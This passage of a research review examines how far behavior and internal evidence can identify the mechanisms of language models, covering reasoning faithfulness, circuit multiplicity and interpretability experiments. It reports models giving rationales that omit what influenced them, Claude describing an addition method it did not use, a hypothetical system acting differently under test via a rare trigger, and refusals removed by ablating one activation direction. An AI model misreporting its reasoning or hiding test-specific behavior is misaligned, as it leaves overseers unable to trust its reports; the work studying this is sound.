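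Some conclusions don't depend on finding the exact program. The programs found for wrong answers were shorter than those the same search found for correct answers. For GPT OSS 120B, the difference was 29% at low reasoning effort and 19% at high effort, which suggests that it uses simpler rules when it reasons less. However, the search could replace lines but not add them, so it would miss many errors that come from overcomplicating a rule.

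### Adding what people say while they decide

One way to narrow down the programs is to record more than the choices. In a *think-aloud* experiment, people say what they are thinking as they work. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used such recordings from 72 people who each made 19 choices between risky options. They ran GeCCo separately for each person, once with the choices alone and once with transcripts of the person's reasoning added to the prompt. In both cases they scored the programs on ten choices left out of the prompt.

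The transcripts lowered the average BIC and led to a better-fitting program for 60% of the people. Xie and colleagues also sorted the programs by the structure of their code. One class calculates the value of each option before comparing them, another uses the difference in value, and a third applies if-then rules. Adding the transcript changed the class of the best program for 69.4% of the people.

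It is hard to tell how much of this change came from the transcripts. If the three classes were equally common and the two searches for each person were independent, about 67% of people would change class by chance. Running the search twice on choices alone would show how often the class changes without new information. The first two classes can also be two ways of writing the same model, because with two options, a softmax over their values gives the same probabilities as one applied to the difference between them. The lower BIC is better evidence that the transcripts helped, although ten choices per person is very little data.

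### Could a language model's written reasoning do the same?

Many language models already produce the equivalent of a transcript in their reasoning text. LeGris and colleagues suggest using this text to study how models arrive at their rules. Its value depends on whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer.

A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which reordering the options or adding a hint changed a model's answer. The model then wrote a plausible argument for the new answer without mentioning the order or the hint. Models also sometimes correct an error in their reasoning without showing the correction in the text. A search that relied on such text would produce a program based on the stated argument and miss the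 order bias, which may be the best predictor of the choices.

The faithfulness of written reasoning varies with the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, but that models may keep writing long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models were much more faithful than other models, though the study tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be most useful for tasks that a model can't solve without it.

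The closest tests compare the reasons a language model gives with a model fitted to its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni had language models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in safety and effectiveness, and name the attribute that mattered most. The fitted model predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the language model named only 61% of the time. If two attributes favor the chosen option, naming one of them at random would match half the time. Some mismatches may come from errors in the fitted model, which mispredicted a fifth of the choices.

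*Self-Interpretability* (2025) avoids part of this problem by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices with particular attribute weights, then asking the models to report those weights. The reports correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at .54 and .50, and training on examples of accurate reports improved them. The models could not have guessed the new weights from general knowledge, so their reports contained information about how they decide. But a correlation of .5 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained.

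These results support using written reasoning to suggest programs and new choices to select among them. If a model writes that its opponent repeats a move after winning, the search can propose a program that tracks this, and the researcher can test that program by changing the listed outcomes. A useful control would be to run the search with reasoning from unrelated games. If that helped just as much, the benefit would not come from what the model wrote about its own choices.

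A model may also state its strategy faithfully but be unable to carry it out, so the statement fails to predict its choices. When Foster told six language models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, none did so reliably without a tool for generating random numbers. Researchers would also have less text to work with for the three commercial models in that study, because the providers return only summaries of the reasoning.

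## Can behavior alone settle which mechanism a network uses?

A longer list of candidate programs improves a behavioral comparison, but four obstacles can still keep it from finding the right mechanism. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example that can illustrate all four. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5, one at a time, and returns each one unchanged.

It may simply repeat its input. But it may also compute

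(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

because the product is zero for each of the first five numbers. Two models can agree on every item in a test and still differ elsewhere. A diagnostic item removes this obstacle. For an input of 6, repetition gives 6 and the formula gives 126.

The true procedure may also be missing from the comparison. A researcher who considered only "repeat the input" and "add one to the input" would have chosen repetition after five trials. The network's output for the input 6 then shows that both are wrong. A test of absolute fit is meant to detect this kind of failure, but it doesn't identify the correct procedure, so the researcher has to add candidates by hand or by automated search.

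Now suppose the computer ends its calculation by adding (2n − n) instead of n. It takes an extra step but returns the same answer for every number. Buller calls two procedures *weakly equivalent* if they always give the same outputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also pass through corresponding states. Only evidence about the steps can distinguish weakly equivalent procedures, as with the two ways of checking nested brackets.

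The last obstacle is a system that behaves differently under test than in use. The computer might return 126 for 6 only when the request comes from a known test program. Tests that look exactly like ordinary use might reveal this, and so might records of ordinary use, but clever test items won't. Even these methods can miss a rare trigger. If one particular string of eight lowercase letters changes the behavior, a million random strings of that kind have about one chance in 200,000 of including it.

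When an experimenter can try every possible input, the only one of the four obstacles that remains is that different mechanisms can compute the same function. Psychologists were arguing about this problem long before language models existed.

### A change of code and a change of process

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether people imagine an object using something like a picture or a set of abstract statements. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavior could not decide between the two. An experiment always tests stored information together with the processes that use it, and a change in the processes can offset a change in what is stored.

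Anderson's example is a task in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It repeatedly turns the grid by a small angle until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored copy. The other model stores statements about the letter's lines, including the angle at which the letter is tilted, and repeatedly subtracts a small amount from that angle. If each step is 5 degrees, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes 12 steps in both models. If the steps also take equally long, the models predict the same answers and reaction times.

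The general recipe needs a translation f from the first model's code into the second's, and a reverse translation f⁻¹. If the first model changes its code by a process T, the second can use

T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

The new process translates back, applies the original process and translates the result again. These three steps can often be replaced by a simpler one. In the letter example, they amount to changing the angle. Neural networks allow the same kind of substitution, since doubling a unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

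The recipe works only if the second code keeps every distinction the first one uses. A model that stores only an object's color can't imitate one that also responds to shape, whatever processes it has. An experiment can therefore tell a color rule from an exemplar model that uses both features.

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. Hayes-Roth rejected both the claim that behavioral data cannot distinguish alternative models and the assumption that an invertible function links the states of rival theories. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

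The reply is convincing for models that specify their processes. Suppose the statement model compares letters one line at a time, while the grid model compares all the squares at once. Letters with more lines should then take longer to match only in the statement model, and an experiment can check this. Anderson could always propose a different statement model, but it may look contrived. He discusses results by Cooper that seemed to show that complexity slows people down when they match verbal material but not pictures. He concedes that a theory with a single code for both could explain this only by supposing that people hold back some of their capacity on the verbal material.

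Data can therefore refute a particular model. Anderson agrees, and adds that refuting one model also refutes every model that mimics it. But his argument rules out using behavior to prove the general claim that people use pictures rather than statements, because someone can always combine the rejected form of representation with new processes to fit the data. The same limit applies to distinguishing rules from analogy in the work on GPT-J's invented nouns.

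Anderson hoped that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice, but a single code for all information is simpler, while separate codes for pictures, word sequences and abstract statements are more efficient. Buller gives a reason to distrust efficiency as a criterion. In a 1966 experiment by Sternberg, people saw up to six digits and then judged whether another digit had been among them. Their reaction times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it. People apparently searched the whole list even after finding the digit, which is inefficient.

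Reaction times are more useful if researchers read them as a sign of how many operations a person performs. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, imagines two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. The first calculates the times from an equation, while in the second they follow from the number of operations. He argues that psychologists would prefer the second because they want to know the steps as well as the outputs. This approach doesn't help with a standard language model's one-token answers, because they all take the same number of layers.

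Anderson allowed that physiological data could settle the question, but he doubted that anyone would find such data. Researchers who have a network's weights are in a much better position to settle it.

### Two networks with the same outputs

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built two networks that show exactly how much a recording can add. Each has four units that are either on or off and all update at the same time. In the *recurrent* network, whose connections form loops, each unit receives input from the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on. The four units get this right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a chain without loops. Its first unit turns on or off at random, and each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy.

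The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and from unit 3 in the chain. The chain's output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578.

In the recurrent network, the output depends on units 2, 3 and 4 after the first update, and each of those depends on three starting states. The starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 each affect the output through two of these units, so each one's effect cancels out. Unit 1's starting state affects it through all three, so without errors the output would always match the input. With the errors, it matches 57.8% of the time, exactly as in the chain, so no number of trials at this delay can distinguish the two networks.

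Recording a single unit inside the network can settle which mechanism it uses. After the first update, unit 2 in the chain depends only on unit 1, while unit 2 in the recurrent network also depends on units 3 and 4. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 17 trials when recording one interior unit and about four trials when recording all four units.

Whether the two networks can be told apart by their outputs also depends on the delay. After four updates, the chain's output comes from a random setting of its first unit, so it matches the input 50% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the recurrent network. Outputs alone could then separate them, but reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 10,000 trials with a perfect sensor. He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any delay the experimenter picks, there is a loop-free network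 with identical outputs at that delay. Their result limits what each experiment can show, but a different recording or intervention can get around that limit.

### How much evidence a claim needs

He and colleagues turn this into a general measure, the *information distance* D*:

D* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ × KL(a, θ′)]

For a given claim about a network's mechanism, each θ′ is an alternative mechanism that would make the claim false, and each a is a kind of trial the experimenter can run. KL(a, θ′) is the average evidence against θ′ from one trial of kind a, and wₐ is the share of trials of that kind. The minimum is taken over the alternatives, so it measures the evidence per trial against the one that a given plan of trials has the most difficulty ruling out. The maximum is taken over plans, so it corresponds to the plan that gives the most evidence per trial against its hardest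 alternative.

If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim with a controlled risk of error. For a claim that is true of the recurrent network and false of the chain, output trials at the two-update delay have a D* of zero, because the chain fits them perfectly. If D* is positive, a procedure that accepts false claims with probability at most α, and is sure to accept this true one eventually, needs on average at least

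ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3.

Suppose the claim is that changing a certain part of a network changes its answer on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is p, the hardest false alternative is a rate of exactly 90%, and the evidence per trial is

p × ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.1)

For a true rate of 95%, this is 0.0167, so the claim needs at least 180 trials. For a true rate of 91%, it is 0.00057, and the minimum rises to about 5,200 trials. Near the threshold, halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials required.

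Studies that estimate a success rate directly from a small sample are unreliable for judging claims that are only narrowly true or false. In tests on six language models, He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts led to accepting a false claim 38% of the time when the claim was off by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was still 16%.

### Equal accuracy, different parts

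He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in the random seed. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that occurs only once. The ten finished models were 91% to 99% accurate.

To find the parts that carry the answer, He and colleagues ran each model on a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is John. They then copied the outputs of selected *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text, from the second run into the first. If this made "John" the more likely output, those heads carried the answer. A set of heads passed if copying its outputs switched the answer in more than 90% of 1,000 sentence pairs.

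In two of the models, a single head out of 144 was enough. Four models needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining model, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads. These numbers can also change within a single training run. In the most closely followed run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29% at the end.

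Models with equal accuracy can still behave differently, and the ten models may well answer differently on other sentences. In a second experiment that comes closer to identical behavior, He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of six binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. There are only 64 such sequences, and every network reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

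The number of heads or units is also not a strategy, meaning a series of steps. One network could use three heads for a calculation that another does with one.

Comparing networks' whole patterns of activation tests more directly whether they share a procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, did this for networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hard-coded six procedures as Transformers and made 100 variants of each. Four of the procedures sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

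Sun and Toneva then tested whether a network's activations resembled those of its own variants more than those of another network. If the two networks use the same procedure, there should be no difference, and the score is close to 1. Networks with the same procedure scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method doesn't require anyone to name the procedure, so it could detect a shared strategy that no one has listed as a candidate. However, hard-coded networks are probably easier to separate than trained ones, and the score alone doesn't identify the shared procedure.

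### Too many explanations inside

Internal evidence can rule out some explanations that fit a network's behavior, but several may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three hidden units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

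Researchers commonly start by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

One unit can have two labels. For example, its activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "true", and AND if the cutoff is 0.7. Either label passes the test as long as the later units are labeled to match.

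The other approach is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units whose activations could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match by changing those activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

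Some of these explanations differ only in trivial ways. A circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two explanations, and the choice between AND and OR arises partly because the method reduces a graded activation to two values. But when two different algorithms pass the same strict intervention test, the test has failed to identify which one the network uses. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

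Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, presumably because it left the network less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

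Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides some evidence that they are not. Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone could shift the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each switch it too. The study is small and judged these switches by the scores of the two answers, without generating text for each subset.

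An intervention on neurons can also have a large effect even when they hold little information about the question being asked. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero and cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with ones from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

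The choice of method adds further variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis and concludes that the evidence does not hold across them. Many circuit studies also miss a distinction made in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). If changing a set of components changes the behavior, that shows the set is sufficient to change it, but not that the set is necessary or that no other set would do the same.

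### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that a unique explanation is the wrong goal. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Similarly, a biologist can study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and none of these is the only correct level.

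This is persuasive where the explanations are compatible, as descriptions of heads and of single neurons can be, but less so for the two XOR algorithms, which give conflicting accounts of the same units at the same level. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Pylyshyn thinks the comparison with physics fails for theories of cognition. Nobody claims that planets use the equations that describe them, so the form of the equations doesn't matter. But two different series of steps can't both be the strategy a system used on a given occasion.

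Two rival explanations are equally useful for controlling a network if they predict the same results for every change that someone might want to make. If they disagree about a change, making that change inside the network can distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends reporting all the explanations that the data allow, then choosing tests that can separate them.

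Many useful claims about a mechanism don't require showing that it is unique. He and colleagues need to find only one set of at most three heads that can switch a model's answer to show that such a set exists. They have to rule out every single head and every pair to show that no smaller set can do the same. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, this took about 1,000 interventions for the single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for the pairs. A researcher who claims to have found *the* mechanism needs this exhaustive search, but it isn't necessary for claiming to have found a way to change the answer.

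### When the function is enough

For some purposes, it is enough to know the function a network computes. A shop that wants to know how often a language model will pick its premium product needs accurate predictions for the prompts the model will receive. Whether the model changes its price weight or adds a fixed bonus matters only if prices later move outside the tested range. Behavior is also enough to decide which of two models to use for a task, or whether a model's choices resemble people's, provided the test covers the right conditions.

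The mechanism matters when someone plans to change the network or when part of it might fail, because two procedures that always agree in an intact network can produce different errors after damage or further training. In Yavuz's experiment, disabling one subset of neurons might not keep the model from answering "France", because another subset might have the same effect as the disabled one.

Refusals of harmful requests are a practical example. He and colleagues studied five language models that refused 65% to 91% of such requests. These rates don't measure how easily someone with access to the weights could turn the refusals off. In each model, the researchers found one direction in the activations whose removal cut refusals to at most 1.4%. They needed no more than 200 live trials per model to confirm that, with the direction removed, the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests.

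## How can fitted models and internal evidence check each other?

Researchers can use a fitted model's latent variables to decide what to look for in a network's activations. They can also use internal evidence to predict behavior. If the network gets its answers by the steps that evidence suggests, it should make the errors those steps produce, and anyone who can prompt it can look for them.

### From choices to activations

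For example, researchers might fit the slot-machine learner to a network's choices and get a learning rate of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 5. They compare this model with rivals and test its absolute fit. They then run it through the recorded choices to get a prediction error for every trial, such as the 0.5 after the first win. Next they search the network's activations for a signal that rises and falls with these errors.

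The search needs control variables because many quantities in a learning task change together. Large payments tend to come with large prediction errors, and errors shrink as the game goes on, so a feature that tracks the last payment or the trial number will also correlate with the prediction error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the photographs in its brain because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for their number. The paper describes similar false findings in networks with random weights. An untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control. It still passes along the payments printed in the prompt, so a match that also appears in the untrained copy does not show that the network learned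 to compute prediction errors.

Finally, researchers change the feature and compare the network's new choices with the fitted model's predictions. Suppose both machines have a value of 0.5 and A has just paid 1. The table shows how changing the prediction error should affect the next choice.

| Change to the prediction error | Error used | A's new value | P(A next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −0.5 | 0.4 | .38 |
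| Removed | 0 | 0.5 | .50 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | .62 |
| Doubled | 1.0 | 0.7 | .73 |

The first and last rows are the most informative. Almost any damage to a network can make its choices more random, and the model predicts the same effect when the error is removed. Damage is much less likely to make the network avoid the machine that just paid out, or prefer it more strongly than before.

### Prediction errors in Llama 3 70B

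Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, followed this procedure with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. In each episode of their main task, Llama first chooses left or right and sees an apple or an orange, but earns no points. It then chooses left or right again and earns points that depend on both choices. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, though the researchers chose at random in the first seven episodes of each game.

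A learner that considers only the immediate payment can't learn which first choice is better, because neither ever pays. *Temporal difference learning* solves this by adding the value of the situation that a choice leads to:

error = r + γ × (highest value available next) − Q

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the learner values the first choice "left" at 4 and has found that the best choice after an apple is worth 9. With γ = 0.99, choosing left and seeing the apple gives an error of 0 + 8.91 − 4 = 4.91, so the value of "left" rises even though the choice brought no immediate reward. With γ = 0, the error is −4 and the value falls.

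Demircan and colleagues compared three models of Llama's choices by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. *Q-learning*, which uses the error above, scored 2,729. A "myopic" version with γ = 0 scored 2,864, and a model that repeats earlier choices scored 5,745. Q-learning's lead of 135 over the myopic model is worth 270 BIC points, while the penalty for an extra parameter would be less than 9. Both models learn the same values for the second choice because nothing follows it, so the lead has to come mainly from the first choices.

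The repetition model was a weak competitor. It did worse than chance, whereas a version with an adjustable sensitivity could always match chance with the sensitivity set to zero. Llama may well have some tendency to repeat itself, and Demircan and colleagues suggest adding such a tendency to the Q-learning model to improve its fit.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from each of Llama's 80 blocks of layers. The feature that best matched the prediction error was in block 34, with a correlation of .58. With thousands of recorded choices, that correlation is far too high to be a chance result of searching many features, but it leaves about two-thirds of the feature's variation unexplained. The comparison is also not fully independent of the fitting, because the Q-learning model averaged its errors over the last four steps, and the researchers chose four partly for how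 well it matched the activations.

Setting the prediction-error feature to zero before each choice lowered Llama's scores and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. As a control, the researchers zeroed the feature in the same block that correlated least with the prediction error, and this did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. The control is helpful, but zeroing a feature that Llama hardly uses would give the same result, so a better control would be a feature that is equally active but unrelated to the prediction error. The researchers also fixed the prediction-error feature at −10, which made features in later blocks track values and errors less closely. This fits the idea that later blocks use the feature to compute values. A stronger test would be to reverse the feature and see whether Llama avoids a choice that was just rewarded, as in the first row of the table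 above.

### Two tasks with known answers

In the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning programs to find a goal on a five-by-five grid, so they didn't have to infer the latent variables. They gave Llama the records of the programs' moves and had it predict each next move. Llama predicted the same moves less accurately when they replaced the rewards in the prompt with random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just the pattern of moves.

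Llama's features were a closer match to the values that had produced the moves than to myopic values or the values of a learner trained on random rewards. The researchers then zeroed four features that each had a correlation of at least .75 with the prediction error. This made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while zeroing unrelated features barely affected them. These results show that Llama can track another learner's values, but not that it uses such values to make its own choices, a question the first task addressed.

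The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 words produced by a random walk among 15 connected points and had to predict each next word. The points formed three groups of five. Each point had four neighbors, so the highest possible average accuracy was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

A learner could predict the next word well by counting how often each word follows another. It could also use temporal difference learning to estimate how often it will soon visit each point, an estimate called the *successor representation*. Predicting the next word requires only the counts, so Llama's near-perfect accuracy can't show whether it also learned the successor representation. Its activations matched the successor representation better, with a highest correlation of .62 compared with .49 for the counts. The gap was larger for the error signals, at .60 compared with .18.

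Removing the feature that best matched the successor representation lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, so Llama used that feature. But points in the same group have similar successor representations, so a feature that only marked the group would also correlate with them. Testing Llama on groups whose connections change partway through could help distinguish the two explanations, because a learner that tracks successor representations and one that tracks groups would update their estimates at different speeds.

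Demircan and colleagues studied one language model, Llama, and trained separate autoencoders for each task. Later work has applied the approach to other models and other latent variables. For example, Guiomar and colleagues traced the belief variables of a fitted model in gpt-oss-20b. Their study did not model reward learning, so it supports the procedure but does not replicate the Llama result.

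### From a circuit to its errors

Arithmetic suits the opposite procedure because every problem has one right answer and a wrong answer can reveal the method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of four language models that solve problems such as 226 − 68. One of the models was GPT-J, which formed nouns from invented adjectives, but most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B.

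The researchers found a circuit that kept 96% of the model's performance when they replaced all other activations with averages. Each type of problem required only about 200 neurons per layer in the later layers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active in subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and it makes all the numbers in that range more likely. For each of the four operations, the researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to such a pattern. They call the collection a *bag of heuristics*, in which many neurons make the right number more likely but none finds it alone.

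To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the pattern and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several patterns supporting each answer.

The account should also predict the model's errors. Suppose one group of neurons favors results between 150 and 180, another favors even results, and a third favors results that end in 8. All three groups favor 158, 168 and 178, so when the correct answer is 158 and the model gets it wrong, it should answer 168 more often than 157, even though 157 is closer.

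Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, which ruled out a shortage of matching neurons as the cause. However, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support in the wrong cases. This explains some of the failures but doesn't predict which wrong number the model gives. The 96% figure doesn't predict that either, because the researchers measured it on problems that the model had solved correctly.

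### What Claude did and what it reported

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92. The other uses a kind of lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described a different method, the one taught in schools. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The internal analysis found no sign of this method. A researcher who used Claude's description to choose a cognitive model would have chosen the wrong one here, though the description might be accurate when Claude writes out its working before answering.

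The two methods can produce different errors, so we can compare them without the network's weights. The table shows the effect of forgetting to carry in the school method, and of an estimate in the two-path method that is off by somewhat more than 5 in either direction.

| Problem | Correct answer | Forgotten carry | Poor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 or 105 |
| 32 + 54 | 86 | No error | 76 or 96 |

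An answer of 85 to the first problem wouldn't distinguish the methods, but 105 would be evidence against a forgotten carry. Errors of exactly 10 on problems without a carry, such as 32 + 54, would also favor the two-path account. Strong models rarely miss two-digit sums, so an experimenter would probably need longer numbers and would have to stop the model from writing out its working.

Hardly any of the evidence so far is of this kind. The closest is the experiment in which researchers removed a square of sums from GPT-2's training data, and the model then failed on sums in the middle of the square. We would expect this failure if GPT-2 used patterns tied to particular ranges of numbers, but not if it used a general procedure for addition. The result fits a bag of heuristics, but it also fits an exemplar model that compares whole problems. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the models in which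 researchers found the circuits.

Internal interventions have given more specific results. The Anthropic researchers noticed that Claude's lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year of publication, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, which should give a last digit of 8, the model's prediction changed to 1998. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the predicted digit. If sums and citations depend on the same lookup table, a model that often gets 6 + 9 wrong in sums should also tend to get such dates wrong, which anyone could test with prompts.

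### Fitting a mixture to outputs under intervention

Sometimes several mechanisms give the same answer to every ordinary question, and an intervention is needed to make their answers differ. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies how language models recall pairs from a prompt. Suppose the prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Three mechanisms could each produce the answer "tea". A *positional* mechanism uses the fact that Tim is in the fourth pair to look up the fourth drink or food. A *lexical* mechanism looks for the pair that contains "Tim". A *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer to "tea" that an earlier step already produced.

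To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt that paired Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam, and Tim with tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the last word's activations from this run into the run on the first prompt, shortly before the model retrieved its answer.

| Mechanism | What the copied activations contain | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
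| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

"Pie" was also the answer to the second prompt, so the copied activations might have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers used a different second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the first prompt. Copying activations from the same layer did not make the model answer "cod", but copying them from the next layer did. The earlier layer therefore seems to hold a pointer, which cannot retrieve a word that is missing from the first prompt.

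With 20 groups of items in the prompt, the positional mechanism worked well for the first and last groups. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many others came from neighboring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combination with a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on p, and its width σ depends on the position in the list. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights can differ between groups. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

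The researchers fitted the formula to the outputs of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, after interventions with all 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They used 70% of the combinations to find the parameters. The formula scored .95 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A model with only a positional mechanism that always picks the exact position scored .44, below the .50 for giving every group the same probability. Keeping all three mechanisms but replacing the bell curve with the exact position lowered the score to .85.

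This is a cognitive model in every respect except its data, which come from interventions because ordinary answers could never have revealed the three weights. But the researchers averaged 150 interventions for each combination before fitting. An average with peaks at three groups could come from a model that blends the mechanisms on every prompt or from one that uses different mechanisms on different prompts. The formula predicts the average well in both cases, so distinguishing them would require fitting the individual outputs.

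The formula also suggests errors to look for in ordinary use. If the positional signal is vague in the middle of a list, wrong answers there should come mostly from neighboring groups. Adding unrelated sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. At 10,000 tokens, it also left almost no positional information in the first half of the list, except for the first group, so models should make more of these errors in long prompts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

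### Internal signals as a source of new models

Researchers can also use a network's activations to improve a model of human decisions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 clusters of features that respond to similar tasks, then described each cluster's function. The descriptions were better than three simpler methods at predicting how strongly the clusters would respond to new texts, and changing a cluster's activity shifted the output in the direction its description suggested.

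Sun and colleagues then had language models simulate people's behavior in decision experiments and looked for clusters that suggested a strategy missing from the classical model. One experiment was a two-step task related to the one Llama played. The search builds on *scientific regret minimization*, a method that focuses on choices a flexible predictor gets right and the cognitive model gets wrong, because a better cognitive model could explain them. The active clusters suggest what to add to the cognitive model. They report that the revised models predicted held-out human choices better than the originals did.

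The improvement on held-out choices supports the revised models regardless of where the idea came from, as it did for programs written by an automated search. It does not show that people and language models share a mechanism, and Sun and colleagues do not claim biological equivalence. Repeating the search with descriptions of randomly chosen clusters would show how much the internal signals contribute.

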